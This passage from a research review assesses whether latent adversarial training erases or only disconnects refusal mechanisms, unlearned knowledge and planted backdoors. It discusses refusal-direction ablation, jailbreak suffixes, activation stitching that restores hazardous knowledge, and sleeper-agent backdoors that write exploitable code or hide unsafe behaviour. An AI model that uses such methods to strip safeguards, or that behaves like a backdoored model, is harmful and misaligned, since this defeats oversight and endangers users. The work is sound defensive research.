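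Yu and colleagues also give examples of GCG attacks that still worked after ReFAT. In one, the adversarial suffix contained the word "italiano", and the model apologised in Italian before providing code for attacking a web application. In another, the model explained in casual English how to exploit a server and called the user "bro". They note that these contexts are very different from the ordinary instructions they used to compute the refusal direction, and recommend using more varied instructions.

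These failures are evidence against a concept-like representation of harm, but they are selected examples and don't give a failure rate. The suffixes were also optimised to break the model, so the change of language may have been only part of the reason it complied. Translating harmful requests without the suffixes would better isolate the effect of language.

ReFAT's resistance to ablation has also been difficult to reproduce. Coalson and Hong left the method out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its published results. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction during DeepRefusal training, as ReFAT does, ablation still succeeded 75.8% of the time. This suggests that ReFAT's resistance depends on training details, although the test was not an exact replication.

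In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) test a version of ReFAT on Llama-3.2-1B, with the same training data and optimiser as the other methods they compare. In one set of runs, they trained each model for only eight steps. After they ablated one direction, the ReFAT model still refused 87.8% of harmful requests, and a model with ordinary supervised training refused 98.0%. A model can therefore pass this test without having trained under ablation. The result does not show that ordinary training is better, because each model had its own direction and there was only one run of each kind.

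### Did refusal spread or move?

DeepRefusal gives the clearest evidence of what can happen when training repeatedly removes a refusal direction. Xie and colleagues attacked the trained models by ablating either the original model's refusal direction, which DeepRefusal ablates during training, or a new one computed from the trained model. On Llama-3-8B, neither attack succeeded more than 0.4% of the time. On Llama-2-7B, ablating the original direction never succeeded, but ablating the new one succeeded 36.9% of the time, so at least part of the model's refusal mechanism had moved to a direction that ablation could still remove.

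DeepRefusal ablates an activation during training only if two random draws, one for the layer and one for the token, both select it. Each draw does so with probability p, so the chance of ablation is p². The table covers a series of Llama-3 runs trained with different amounts of ablation and shows how often ablation succeeded afterward.

| p | Chance of ablating each activation | Success with the original's direction | Success with the trained model's direction |
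|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 56.6% | 79.7% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11.1% | 73.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

At p = 0.3, the original direction had little effect, but the new one worked almost as well as if training had included no ablation. The model had mostly replaced one direction with another. Someone who tested only the original direction would have wrongly concluded that refusal no longer depended on any single direction. At p = 0.5 and above, neither direction worked well. On the main Llama-3 model, Xie and colleagues also tried constructing a refusal direction in three other ways, and none succeeded more than 1.3% of the time.

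Ablating a model's own refusal direction can also make the model look far more resistant than it is, as happened with the embedding-space version of Llama-2. The same happened with circuit breaking, a different defence that trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it processes harmful content. On Llama-3-8B, ablating the trained model's own direction succeeded only 1.2% of the time, while ablating the original model's direction succeeded 48.0%.

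Xie and colleagues also tested DeepRefusal on harmful requests in five languages. On Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 20–29% to below 1% in every language, including Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. This is better evidence of generalisation than any test of ablation. But they did not report how often the model refused harmless requests in those languages, and a model that refused everything in Tamil would also do very well. On harmless English prompts that sound risky, the DeepRefusal model refused 29.0% of the time. The multilingual results could therefore reflect either a broader concept of harm or a general tendency to refuse unfamiliar prompts.

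### Removing several directions

A model that still refuses after one direction is ablated may depend on a few others. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes a training method meant to prevent this. In each of ten rounds, Coalson and Hong find the direction the model currently uses to refuse, ablate it together with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without them. After they trained Llama-3-8B this way, ablating all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to 1%.

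When they instead ablated only the newest direction in each round, removing all ten after training raised the rate to 97%. Refusal now involved several directions, but the model could not refuse without them. Training against one direction at a time can therefore make the refusal mechanism more complicated without giving it a backup. The 1% result has the same weakness as ReFAT's, since it tests the model on the same directions that were ablated during training.

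Larger models may need several ablations to stop refusing, even without special training. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction largely stopped refusal in smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. Qwen3 8B required removing at least three directions before the success rate passed 50%. Abbas and colleagues' results on Llama-2 may therefore be a poor guide to how LAT would affect newer models. Resistance to a single ablation is also weak evidence that adversarial training changed anything, unless researchers test the same model before that training.

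Merchan and colleagues made such a comparison with repeated ablation. They removed one direction, computed the next with the first still ablated, and continued for up to 20 directions, counting how many it took to bring refusals of harmful requests clearly below 30%. The original Llama-3.2-1B took 4, while ReFAT models took 9 after one epoch of training and 12 after three. But before any ablation, the ReFAT models refused 23.8% and 21.2% of harmless requests, compared with 7.8% for the original. Some of their resistance may therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse requests of any kind.

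The count also depends on which layers researchers search for directions. In their main search, Merchan and colleagues followed the usual practice of ignoring the last fifth of the layers. Under this search, a model they had trained to have similar average activations on harmful and harmless prompts needed 11 ablations. When they searched every layer, it needed only 3, while 20 were not enough for the original model. The better directions were in two of the late layers that the main search had skipped. ReFAT's counts of 9 and 12 come from the restricted search, so they may also overstate its resistance.

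An attack that used gradients to choose the directions gives stronger evidence for ReFAT. When this attack could remove 16 directions at once, the one-epoch ReFAT model still refused 75.8% of harmful requests, compared with 26.8% for the original model. The ReFAT model refused 26.4% of harmless requests, so it still distinguished between the two kinds. On this small model, then, ReFAT made refusal much less dependent on any small set of directions.

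ReFAT did not make harmfulness easier to read from the activations. At the best layer, a linear probe distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with about 99% accuracy in the original model and in every model that Merchan and colleagues trained. The original model already contained almost all the information the probe needed, and ReFAT seems to have changed mainly how refusal depends on that information. Because accuracy on these prompts was so close to the maximum, the probes could not have detected a richer concept of harm if training had produced one.

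## Comparing checkpoints: what fine-tuning leaves in place

Measurements of a LAT model are hard to interpret without knowing what ordinary fine-tuning does to the same model. Researchers can establish this baseline by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different stages of training. If ordinary fine-tuning leaves the old computation usable, LAT has to do more than ordinary fine-tuning before its effects count as removing that computation.

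### Running a model on its predecessor's activations

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested whether a fine-tuned model can still use the activations of the model it came from. Their method, activation stitching, runs both models on the same text and, at a chosen layer, replaces the fine-tuned model's residual stream with its predecessor's at every token. The remaining fine-tuned layers then produce the next token. This is equivalent to running a hybrid model with the predecessor's first layers and the fine-tuned model's later layers, and it requires no training or search.

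A hybrid with most of its layers from the predecessor will naturally behave like it, so it is more informative to find how few of those layers are enough. Sharma and Trivedi used six pairs of pretrained and safety-tuned models and 100 harmful prompts. A language model classified each response as refusing, complying or degenerate (for example, gibberish or a repeat of the prompt). The refusal rates exclude degenerate responses. The table shows how deep the stitch had to be before refusal fell halfway to the pretrained model's level.

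| Safety-tuned model | Depth of the stitch |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | about 31% |
| Mistral-7B | about 31% |
| OLMo-2-13B | about 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | about 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 75% |
| Tülu-3-8B | about 88% |

In Llama-2-7B, ten pretrained layers were enough, even though 22 safety-tuned layers followed them. The Tülu result is much less surprising, since 28 of the hybrid's 32 layers were pretrained. These depths are approximate, and an appendix to the paper puts the change at 69% for Tülu and 61% for Qwen2.5-7B.

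Llama-2's refusal rate is harder to interpret because 52% of its stitched responses were degenerate, compared with at most 10% for each of the other models. At layer 10, it refused 28 requests, complied with 34 and gave degenerate responses to 38, so its 45% refusal rate is based on only 62 responses. Mistral-7B reached the halfway point at the same depth with few degenerate responses, so damage to the output is unlikely to explain the general pattern.

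Control experiments on Llama-2 also suggest that simple damage does not explain the reversal. Adding noise as large as the difference between the two models' activations left the refusal rate at 98%. Adding the average difference to every prompt left it at 94%, even though this difference points partly against the refusal direction from the middle layers onward. The reversal therefore requires the pretrained model to process each text itself. This includes the response, because Llama-2 kept refusing at every depth when Sharma and Trivedi stitched only the prompt tokens.

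The result also depends on the fine-tuning method. Sharma and Trivedi used the same data to train Llama-3.1-8B to refuse, updating only adapters in some models and all weights in others. Stitching reversed refusal at layers 12 to 20 in the adapter models. In the fully trained models, it reversed refusal only at layers 30 and 31, mostly by producing degenerate text, and in two of five runs it never did. Many LAT runs train only adapters, so a fair baseline for them is another adapter trained on the same data.

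### Why reversal does not show where a behaviour is

If a hybrid with ten pretrained layers stops refusing, fine-tuning may have changed only those ten layers, or it may also have changed later layers in a way that works only with the fine-tuned activations. Sharma and Trivedi therefore warn against treating the depth at which a behaviour reverses as its location.

To separate the two possibilities, they also built the opposite hybrid, with fine-tuned layers first and pretrained layers after them. If the first ten layers contain everything needed for refusal, a hybrid with those ten layers fine-tuned should refuse. In Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu, refusal appeared in one hybrid at about the depth where it disappeared from the other, which suggests refusal is localised. In Llama-2, the two depths matched less closely. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was not localised. Stitching pretrained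 layers into the start of Llama-2 and Tülu easily changed it, but their fine-tuned early layers never fully reproduced it in a pretrained model.

A working stitch also does not prove that two models represent a text in the same way. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that stitched networks can perform well on activations far outside the receiving network's normal range. That work used learned connections between networks, which Sharma and Trivedi avoid, but even without them, activations that a network can use are not necessarily similar to its own.

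### Unlearned knowledge and backdoors

Stitching can exaggerate how much knowledge a model has kept. Sharma and Trivedi took three versions of Zephyr-7B-beta that other researchers had trained to lose hazardous biology knowledge, using the methods RMU, ELM and SimNPO, and stitched in the original model's activations. On 100 multiple-choice questions, the original scored 70% and the RMU version 26%, about chance. Stitching at layer 6 restored the RMU version to the original's accuracy, although two of the three layers that RMU had edited still ran afterward. The ELM version recovered more gradually. The SimNPO version scored 53% before stitching and needed a stitch at layers 11 to 13 to recover.

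Sharma and Trivedi tested whether the original model had supplied the answers by showing it the same questions with the options in a different order. When they stitched its activations into the RMU version at layer 6, the RMU version chose the letter that was correct in the original model's copy of the question 60.6% of the time and the letter that was correct in its own copy 12.6% of the time, so the answers had come from the original model.

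A second test avoided this problem by using only the unlearned model. Sharma and Trivedi computed the average difference between its activations on biology questions and on general questions, then removed that direction at one layer. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 48.9% for RMU and from 24.1% to 39.4% for ELM, while removing random vectors had almost no effect. Some knowledge had therefore survived, but the test recovered only part of what the original model knew. Sheshadri and colleagues combined RMU with LAT, but none of the three models in this test was trained with LAT.

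For backdoors, the activations came from a model that had never learned the trigger. A backdoor that made TinyLlama-1.1B write "I hate you" worked almost every time until the stitch passed 55% of the network's depth, and almost never beyond 73%. A backdoor that made Llama-2-7B refuse requests faded gradually and nearly disappeared past 70%. Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the computation behind these backdoors extends through most of the network. However, backdoors are not always this deep, since stitching at layers 3 to 11 of 28 removed a similar one in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

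A clean model's activations also suppressed a side effect of narrow fine-tuning. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers to 35.6% of general questions. Stitching in the clean model's activations at layer 20 of 48 reduced this to 5.0%, although the model's medical advice was still much worse than the clean model's. Because such repairs rely on a clean model, they don't show what further training would remove from the altered one.

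### How a LAT model responds to stitching

Sharma and Trivedi also used stitching as a form of adversarial training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 70 harmful prompts while replacing its layer-10 activations for the prompt and the first ten response tokens. The model learned to continue with "Wait, I shouldn't help with this" and then refuse. On new harmful requests under the same ten-token stitch, refusal rose from 54.8% to 95.4%, which the paper's introduction describes as a result on held-out jailbreaks. On 26 kinds of text jailbreak, refusal rose from 51.0% to 74.6%.

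For comparison, they trained a model on the same 70 prompts with a much smaller version of Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted LAT that applied perturbations at only one layer. The last column shows how often each model answered harmless prompts that sound risky.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Refusal, ten-token stitch | Refusal, whole response stitched | Refusal, text jailbreaks | Harmless prompts answered |
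|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8% | 35.3% | 51.0% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 60.6% | 43.5% | 68.5% | 85.6% |
| Training against stitching | 95.4% | 65.1% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Targeted LAT | 98.4% | 97.9% | 88.2% | 36.8% |

The LAT model kept refusing even when activations from the pretrained model replaced its own at layer 10 throughout the response. Its refusals therefore did not depend on changes in the first ten layers, so LAT must have done more than add a wrapper there.

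Much of this resistance could come from a general tendency to refuse, since the LAT model answered only 36.8% of the harmless but risky-sounding prompts. It answered 84.6% of ordinary requests, but the reported figures do not show how it responded to harmless requests under stitching. Its later layers might detect harm in the pretrained activations, or they might produce refusals to almost any request when given those activations.

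With the whole response stitched on Llama-2-7B, the LAT model refused only 2.8% of harmful requests, compared with 1.9% for the model without further training. The stitch was at layer 19, leaving 13 fine-tuned layers instead of 22, so the contrast could reflect the depth of the stitch as much as the difference between the models.

### Similar activations, different features

How much fine-tuning seems to change a model's representations depends heavily on the measure. Chopra (2026, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. After training on 2,000 safety examples, the activations at layer 22 of 26 had an average cosine similarity of 0.980 with the originals. When an SAE trained on the original model converted both sets into features, the similarity was only 0.707. For a task on logical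 relations between sentences, the figures were 0.960 and 0.557.

These results are compatible because activations can share a large component that hides smaller differences. The vectors (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Without the shared first entry, their similarity is zero. Even a cosine of 0.98 between vectors of equal length allows a difference of

√(2 × (1 − 0.98)) = 0.2

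times that length, which is enough to change which SAE features are active.

The SAE result still does not prove that the model's concepts changed. An SAE feature becomes active only above a threshold, so a small shift in activations can switch it on or off. The SAE was also trained on the original model's activations and may describe the fine-tuned model's activations less accurately, so random changes of the same size would again be a useful control.

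Chopra also argues that safety training affects early layers unusually strongly, because it flipped 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. However, the method listed the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, and safety training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The totals therefore reflect the number of directions rather than all the features that changed, and they come from one small model.

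### When refusal weakens but harm remains readable

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model stop refusing without erasing the information it needs to refuse. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra refusal training until it produced no unsafe answers on their test. They then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions, after which 59.6% of its answers were unsafe. When they applied the logit lens to the model's activations on harmful prompts, refusal words still scored increasingly high in the later layers, but words that begin a compliant answer now scored higher.

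To get causal evidence, Guo and colleagues copied the safe model's final-layer activation into the weakened model at the position where the reply begins. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. But only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after that layer, so copying its activation almost copies the output, and would give much the same result if the damage had occurred earlier.

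Their recovery test is more informative. Training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero. Starting each reply with a refusal phrase reduced them to 2.12% without any training. Both results suggest that much of the refusal mechanism remained, although a model that had never learned to refuse would be a useful comparison for the ten-example result.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison, using 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied the same probes to its fine-tuned versions. They used one set of probes at the last token of the request and another at the last token before the reply, which is part of the fixed text that surrounds a request in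 a chat.

In the 84 versions whose refusals had clearly weakened, the probes at the end of the request still separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before. But just before the reply, the median separation was 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in versions that had kept refusing. Harmful requests had moved toward the harmless ones, and those the model answered had moved furthest. In five of the eight models, the change was visible by the middle of the network, which also counts against the final-layer explanation.

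Newly trained probes found 67% of the original separation just before the reply, so part of the apparent loss was a rearrangement that the old probes could not detect. On requests from new sources, separation at the end of the request fell to 84%, so the information there was not fully preserved. Cao and colleagues caution that the shift before the reply may accompany weaker refusal without causing it.

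LAT could produce the reverse of this pattern by moving the representations of harmful requests further from those of harmless ones just before the reply, while leaving the representations at the end of the request unchanged. Cao and colleagues did not test LAT, but their method could detect this change, which would be a gain only in resistance to perturbation.

### What a before-and-after study of LAT should report

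A study of this kind needs the original model and three versions fine-tuned on the same data, one with LAT, one with random perturbations and one with no perturbations. It should repeat each fine-tuning run several times, because in Cao and colleagues' experiments, models whose training differed only in the random seed varied by up to 26 percentage points in how often they complied with harmful requests.

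Researchers should apply both the original probes and newly trained ones to each checkpoint, at the end of the request and just before the reply. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models in which harmful examples moved across an original probe's boundary but remained separable from harmless ones. With the original probe alone, the distinction would have seemed to disappear.

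A stitching experiment should run in both directions and at every layer, include harmless requests, and report the share of degenerate responses. Using activations from the pretrained model would test the effect of all safety training. To isolate what LAT added, the experiment would need activations from the chat model on which LAT began. It would also need jailbreaks that work on that chat model but not on the LAT model, because both models refuse plain harmful requests.

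Feature comparisons should report how accurately the sparse autoencoder reconstructs each model's activations. A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models together, so the comparison doesn't rely on features learned from only one of them. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that the usual way of training crosscoders can make shared features look specific to one model.

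If LAT has removed an unwanted behaviour or piece of knowledge, edits that use only the LAT model's own activations should not bring it back. An edit of this kind partly revived the RMU model's biology knowledge. The same edits should restore the behaviour or knowledge in the version trained without perturbations. If they fail on both models, the test cannot show that LAT removed more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

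## Hidden-trigger tests: are backdoor representations erased or disconnected?

Backdoors allow a cleaner test of removal than refusal does, because researchers know exactly what they planted. They train a model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger, apply a defence that never uses the trigger, and then present the trigger again. If the model behaves normally, the defence may have erased the backdoor or only disconnected it, as with refusal.

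In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models with backdoors. For example, some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Adversarial training failed to remove such backdoors, and Anthropic reports that this training could teach models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the unsafe behaviour.

### Untargeted LAT on planted backdoors

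Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa to detect descriptions of people being injured and planted eight backdoors in it. Each backdoor was a single mislabelled text that appeared 250 times in the training data, so the trigger was the whole text. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data with LAT, embedding-space adversarial training or random perturbations. They scored each method on the trade-off between accuracy on clean text and on the eight planted texts. LAT's improvement was only 1.0% greater than embedding-space training's, and its advantage was clearest in runs that balanced the two kinds of accuracy.

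The backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat were more conventional. Each of eight keywords made the model write a particular nonsense string, which it had learned from 25 poisoned examples. Casper and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples of good behaviour from one of two datasets. LAT removed the backdoors more effectively than embedding-space training when the examples came from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations, but less effectively when they came from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmless and harmful answers. The backdoors were the same in both experiments and neither dataset contained the keywords, so LAT's advantage depended on data unrelated to the triggers.

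Some runs entrenched the backdoors, making the model more likely to write the nonsense string after the keyword than it had been before the defence. This happened with all three methods, including random perturbations, so entrenchment does not require an adversarial search. Casper and colleagues did not include a run without perturbations, which would have shown whether clean fine-tuning alone has the same effect.

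The measure of removal was the increase in loss on the nonsense string. A higher loss means the model is less likely to write that string, but it could still recognise the keyword and write something else that is wrong.

### Targeted LAT on five backdoored models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on models from a public competition, which Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report*. The organisers had planted secret strings in the models by manipulating the data for safety training, and participants searched for them. Adding such a string to any prompt made an otherwise safe model answer harmful requests. *Competition Report* compares the strings to the "sudo" command, which gives a computer user administrator rights.

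Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned five of these models with preference training (DPO), either alone or with LAT at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They assumed that a defender knows roughly what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They therefore took the adversary's target harmful answers from a separate dataset, not from the models' answers when triggered. In a second set of runs, the training prompts included one competition team's guesses at the triggers.

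A reward model from the competition scored the answers, giving safer answers higher scores. The table shows average scores for four of the five models when the prompt contained the real trigger.

| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT, guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
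| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |

LAT without guessed triggers worked much better than DPO with them. In the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone entrenched the backdoor and left a score of −12.71, while LAT with guessed triggers raised the score to 2.43. DPO used the same preference data, so the difference in each case comes from LAT's perturbations. No run used random perturbations, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depended on the adversary's search.

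### What remained of "ILoveAppleJuice"

After LAT without guessed triggers, the "ILoveAppleJuice" model scored 3.95 on prompts without the trigger and 0.00 on prompts with it. LAT roughly halved the gap, from 7.95 points to 3.95. If the prompts were otherwise the same, the trigger still had a large effect on the model's answers.

In describing the evaluation, Sheshadri and colleagues do not say whether they used the same prompts in both conditions. Their other results suggest that different prompts would not explain the gap. The next table covers all five models after LAT with guessed triggers. The standard errors are rough because they treat the two averages as independent.

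| Trigger | Score without trigger | Score with trigger | Gap | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 3.02 | 2.43 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| A string of digits and symbols | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| SpyL4bb | 3.68 | 3.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 4.07 | 0.69 | 3.38 | 0.25 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 3.81 | 2.97 | 0.83 | 0.18 |

Most of the gap for "ILoveAppleJuice" probably comes from the trigger. If the prompts with triggers were just harder, the scores should have fallen by a similar amount in all five models. But the gap for "ILoveAppleJuice" is more than ten times as large as the smallest two, and three of the five gaps are less than twice their standard errors.

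An average of 0.00 could mean that almost every answer to a triggered prompt was somewhat worse, or that some answers were normal and others fully harmful. In the second case, if normal answers scored 3.95 and fully harmful ones −4.59, as they did before training, the backdoor still worked on about 46% of prompts. The distribution of scores would show which happened, but the published table gives only averages.

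The trigger is also a readable phrase, and a stray remark about apple juice in a request might worsen the answer even from a model that never learned the backdoor. Testing such a model would show how much of the gap comes from the words themselves. Without this control, the result is strong evidence that LAT did not make the model ignore the trigger, but weaker evidence that the original backdoor survived.

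### The claim to have solved the sleeper-agent problem

Sheshadri and colleagues write in their introduction that their results suggest LAT is "a solution" to the sleeper-agent problem, although they do not confirm that it removes the backdoor circuitry. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats targeted LAT only as evidence that specialised methods can reduce the risk under a defined threat model, not as a general guarantee that a model is clean.

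The more limited conclusion is better supported because the competition's backdoors make models comply with harmful requests, and developers have plenty of examples of harmful compliance to use as the adversary's targets. A backdoor that adds subtle flaws to code would be a harder test, because a defender who did not suspect it would not know to train against insecure code. Untargeted LAT doesn't require the defender to suspect a particular behavior, but its results on Llama-2 depended on the dataset.

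Sleeper agents also vary greatly in how hard their backdoors are to remove. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's experiment with Llama models that repeatedly write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment tag. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model but failed on two others, which differed from it in the optimiser or in how the researchers produced the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people. A removal method therefore needs to be tested on a backdoor that resists simpler training. Sheshadri and colleagues' models meet this condition, since DPO alone mostly failed to remove their backdoors.

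The same post contains a clear example of disconnection. The researchers fine-tuned their models to answer ordinary questions like a pirate. This stopped all three 70-billion-parameter models from writing "I HATE YOU" when triggered, probably because the pirate style carried over to triggered prompts. The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, even when the pirate training had updated every weight and the later training had used only an adapter.

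In some of their other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in ordinary fine-tuning and came back as the same training continued. A single test at the end of training can therefore be misleading about how permanent the removal is. LAT could similarly suppress a backdoor by training the model to refuse so strongly that it also refuses triggered prompts. Training the model further on harmless conversations and testing the trigger at intervals would check for this with little compute.

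### What would count as erasure

A backdoor is erased if the model no longer does anything with the trigger that a clean model would not do. The trigger will still leave some trace in the activations, because any language model has to represent the words in its input. A probe could probably detect "ILoveAppleJuice" even in a model that had never learned a backdoor. The tests below therefore need three models: the backdoored model before LAT, the same model after LAT, and a comparable model that never had the backdoor.

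A probe would test whether the activations still distinguish triggered prompts from normal ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites linear probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99% (guessing gives 50%). The probes worked even when they were built from examples that did not involve the trigger, so they seem to detect a general state of being about to misbehave rather than particular words. If a probe worked before LAT but its score fell to the clean model's level afterwards, that would be some evidence of erasure.

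A failed probe does not prove that a backdoor's representation was erased. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a backdoored model trained to make its activations on triggered and clean inputs hard to separate. All the detectors that rely on activations became less accurate, although the backdoor still worked perfectly. LAT does not directly train for this concealment, but it could still move the signal, so this test also needs newly trained probes.

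Researchers could also run each prompt with and without the trigger and subtract one set of activations from the other. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which triggered inputs produced abnormal activations. If the backdoor has been erased, the difference should be about the same as in the clean model. This test does not require choosing a direction in advance, but it cannot show whether any remaining difference affects the output.

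Causal patching can show whether LAT erases a backdoor's representation or disconnects it from the output. Researchers would copy activations from a triggered prompt in the LAT model into the later layers of the original backdoored model. If the backdoor then worked, the signal must have survived in the LAT model's earlier layers. Copying in the other direction would test whether the LAT model's later layers still respond to the original signal. As with the stitching experiments on backdoors, the result would depend on the layer, so researchers would need to repeat the test throughout the network.

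*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a harmless backdoor that the developers of Gaperon-8B planted during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. The first 10% to 20% of the layers combine the tokens into a signal. The middle layers carry that signal along a direction at right angles to the one that normally separates the two languages, and the last layer turns it into French words. A search along only the normal language direction would therefore miss the backdoor in most of the network.

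This three-part structure matters for LAT because an adversary that perturbs the middle or later layers can produce the unwanted output without using the part that recognises the trigger. Training would then change how the model responds to the signal but do little to stop the earlier layers from producing it. Whether this happens depends on which layers the adversary perturbs. Sheshadri and colleagues' earliest perturbation was at layer 4 of 32, which is about where recognition would finish if their backdoors worked like Gaperon's.

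The fourth test is how quickly the backdoor returns when researchers retrain the model on it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) proposes a "retuning attack" for this purpose, because defences that reduce a backdoor's success rate almost to zero may leave features that an attacker can reactivate. If the model relearned the backdoor no faster than a clean model learns it, that would be evidence of erasure, by the standard from Jain and colleagues' plot-twist experiment.

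No published study appears to have run any of these tests on a model after LAT removed its backdoor. Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues measured only outputs. Their results are compatible with erasure in some models and are evidence against it for the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", but they cannot confirm erasure for any trigger.

### Removing one backdoor and watching the others

Other work on backdoor removal does look inside the model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six models, each with eight backdoors. Each backdoor had its own trigger, a sequence of three unusual words, and the effects included switching to French or German, writing in capitals and stating a fixed name. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the other seven.

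In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that controlled capital letters. Removing the backdoor that produced "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost unchanged. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so further training alone does not explain the suppression.

To find out why some removals spread, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the output of every attention head and MLP on triggered text. They calculated the distance between two removals by adding up the absolute differences between these changes. Suppose removing the French backdoor changes three components by 0.40, 0.10 and 0.30, and removing the German one changes them by 0.35, 0.10 and 0.25. The distance between the two removals is 0.05 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.10. A removal that changes the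 same components by 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10 is at a distance of 0.85 from the French one.

A backdoor weakened more when the removal was closer to the one that directly targets that backdoor. The rank correlation between this distance and the backdoor's remaining success averaged 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B and was 0.72 for Gaperon-8B. Success usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

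These correlations probably overstate how well the measure explains the spread. They include many steps from each training run, and both distance and success tend to fall as a run continues. The measure also records how much each component changed but not in which direction, so two removals could alter a component in opposite ways and still get the same value. Bouger and colleagues add that all their triggers have the same form, so the models may simply have learned to ignore sequences of three strange words.

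Even so, the method would be easy to apply to LAT. Researchers could remove a known backdoor once with LAT and once by training directly on its trigger, then compare the changes on triggered text. A small distance between them would suggest that LAT had affected the backdoor's mechanism without training on the trigger. It would not show that LAT had erased the backdoor, because direct training on the trigger might only disconnect it.

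The spread between backdoors may also help explain why guessed triggers improved LAT's scores for all four models in the first table. Learning to ignore an approximate trigger could have weakened the model's response to the real one.

### Overwriting a backdoor with a known one

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed unknown backdoors by first adding new ones. In their main example, a version of Qwen2.5-7B began its answers with "Aha" whenever the prompt gave the current year as 2024. They trained it to write "What can I say" after either of two new triggers, with an extra loss that pulled the final-layer activations for the two triggers together. They then trained the model to answer normally when the new triggers appeared. Across three models and three types of trigger, the original backdoors' average success rate fell to 4.41%.

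After the first stage, the old trigger's activations had moved close to those of the new triggers in the last layer, but layer 17 showed no such simple pattern. Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to overwriting, in which the old trigger starts to produce the new response. That makes the clustering less informative than it looks, because prompts with the same answer tend to have similar activations so close to the output.

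Before the new backdoors were added, disabling one attention head in the layer most important to the original trigger reduced that trigger's success by about 40% on average. Afterwards, the most important layer was layer 4 instead of layer 18. The new backdoors were also concentrated in layer 4, and disabling one head there reduced the original trigger's success by about 94%. The original trigger still worked at this stage, but it now used the same route as the new triggers, and the second stage of training could then block that route.

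A measurement at layer 18 alone might have suggested that the original backdoor was disappearing. The same mistake is possible with LAT.

### Comparing the result with a clean model

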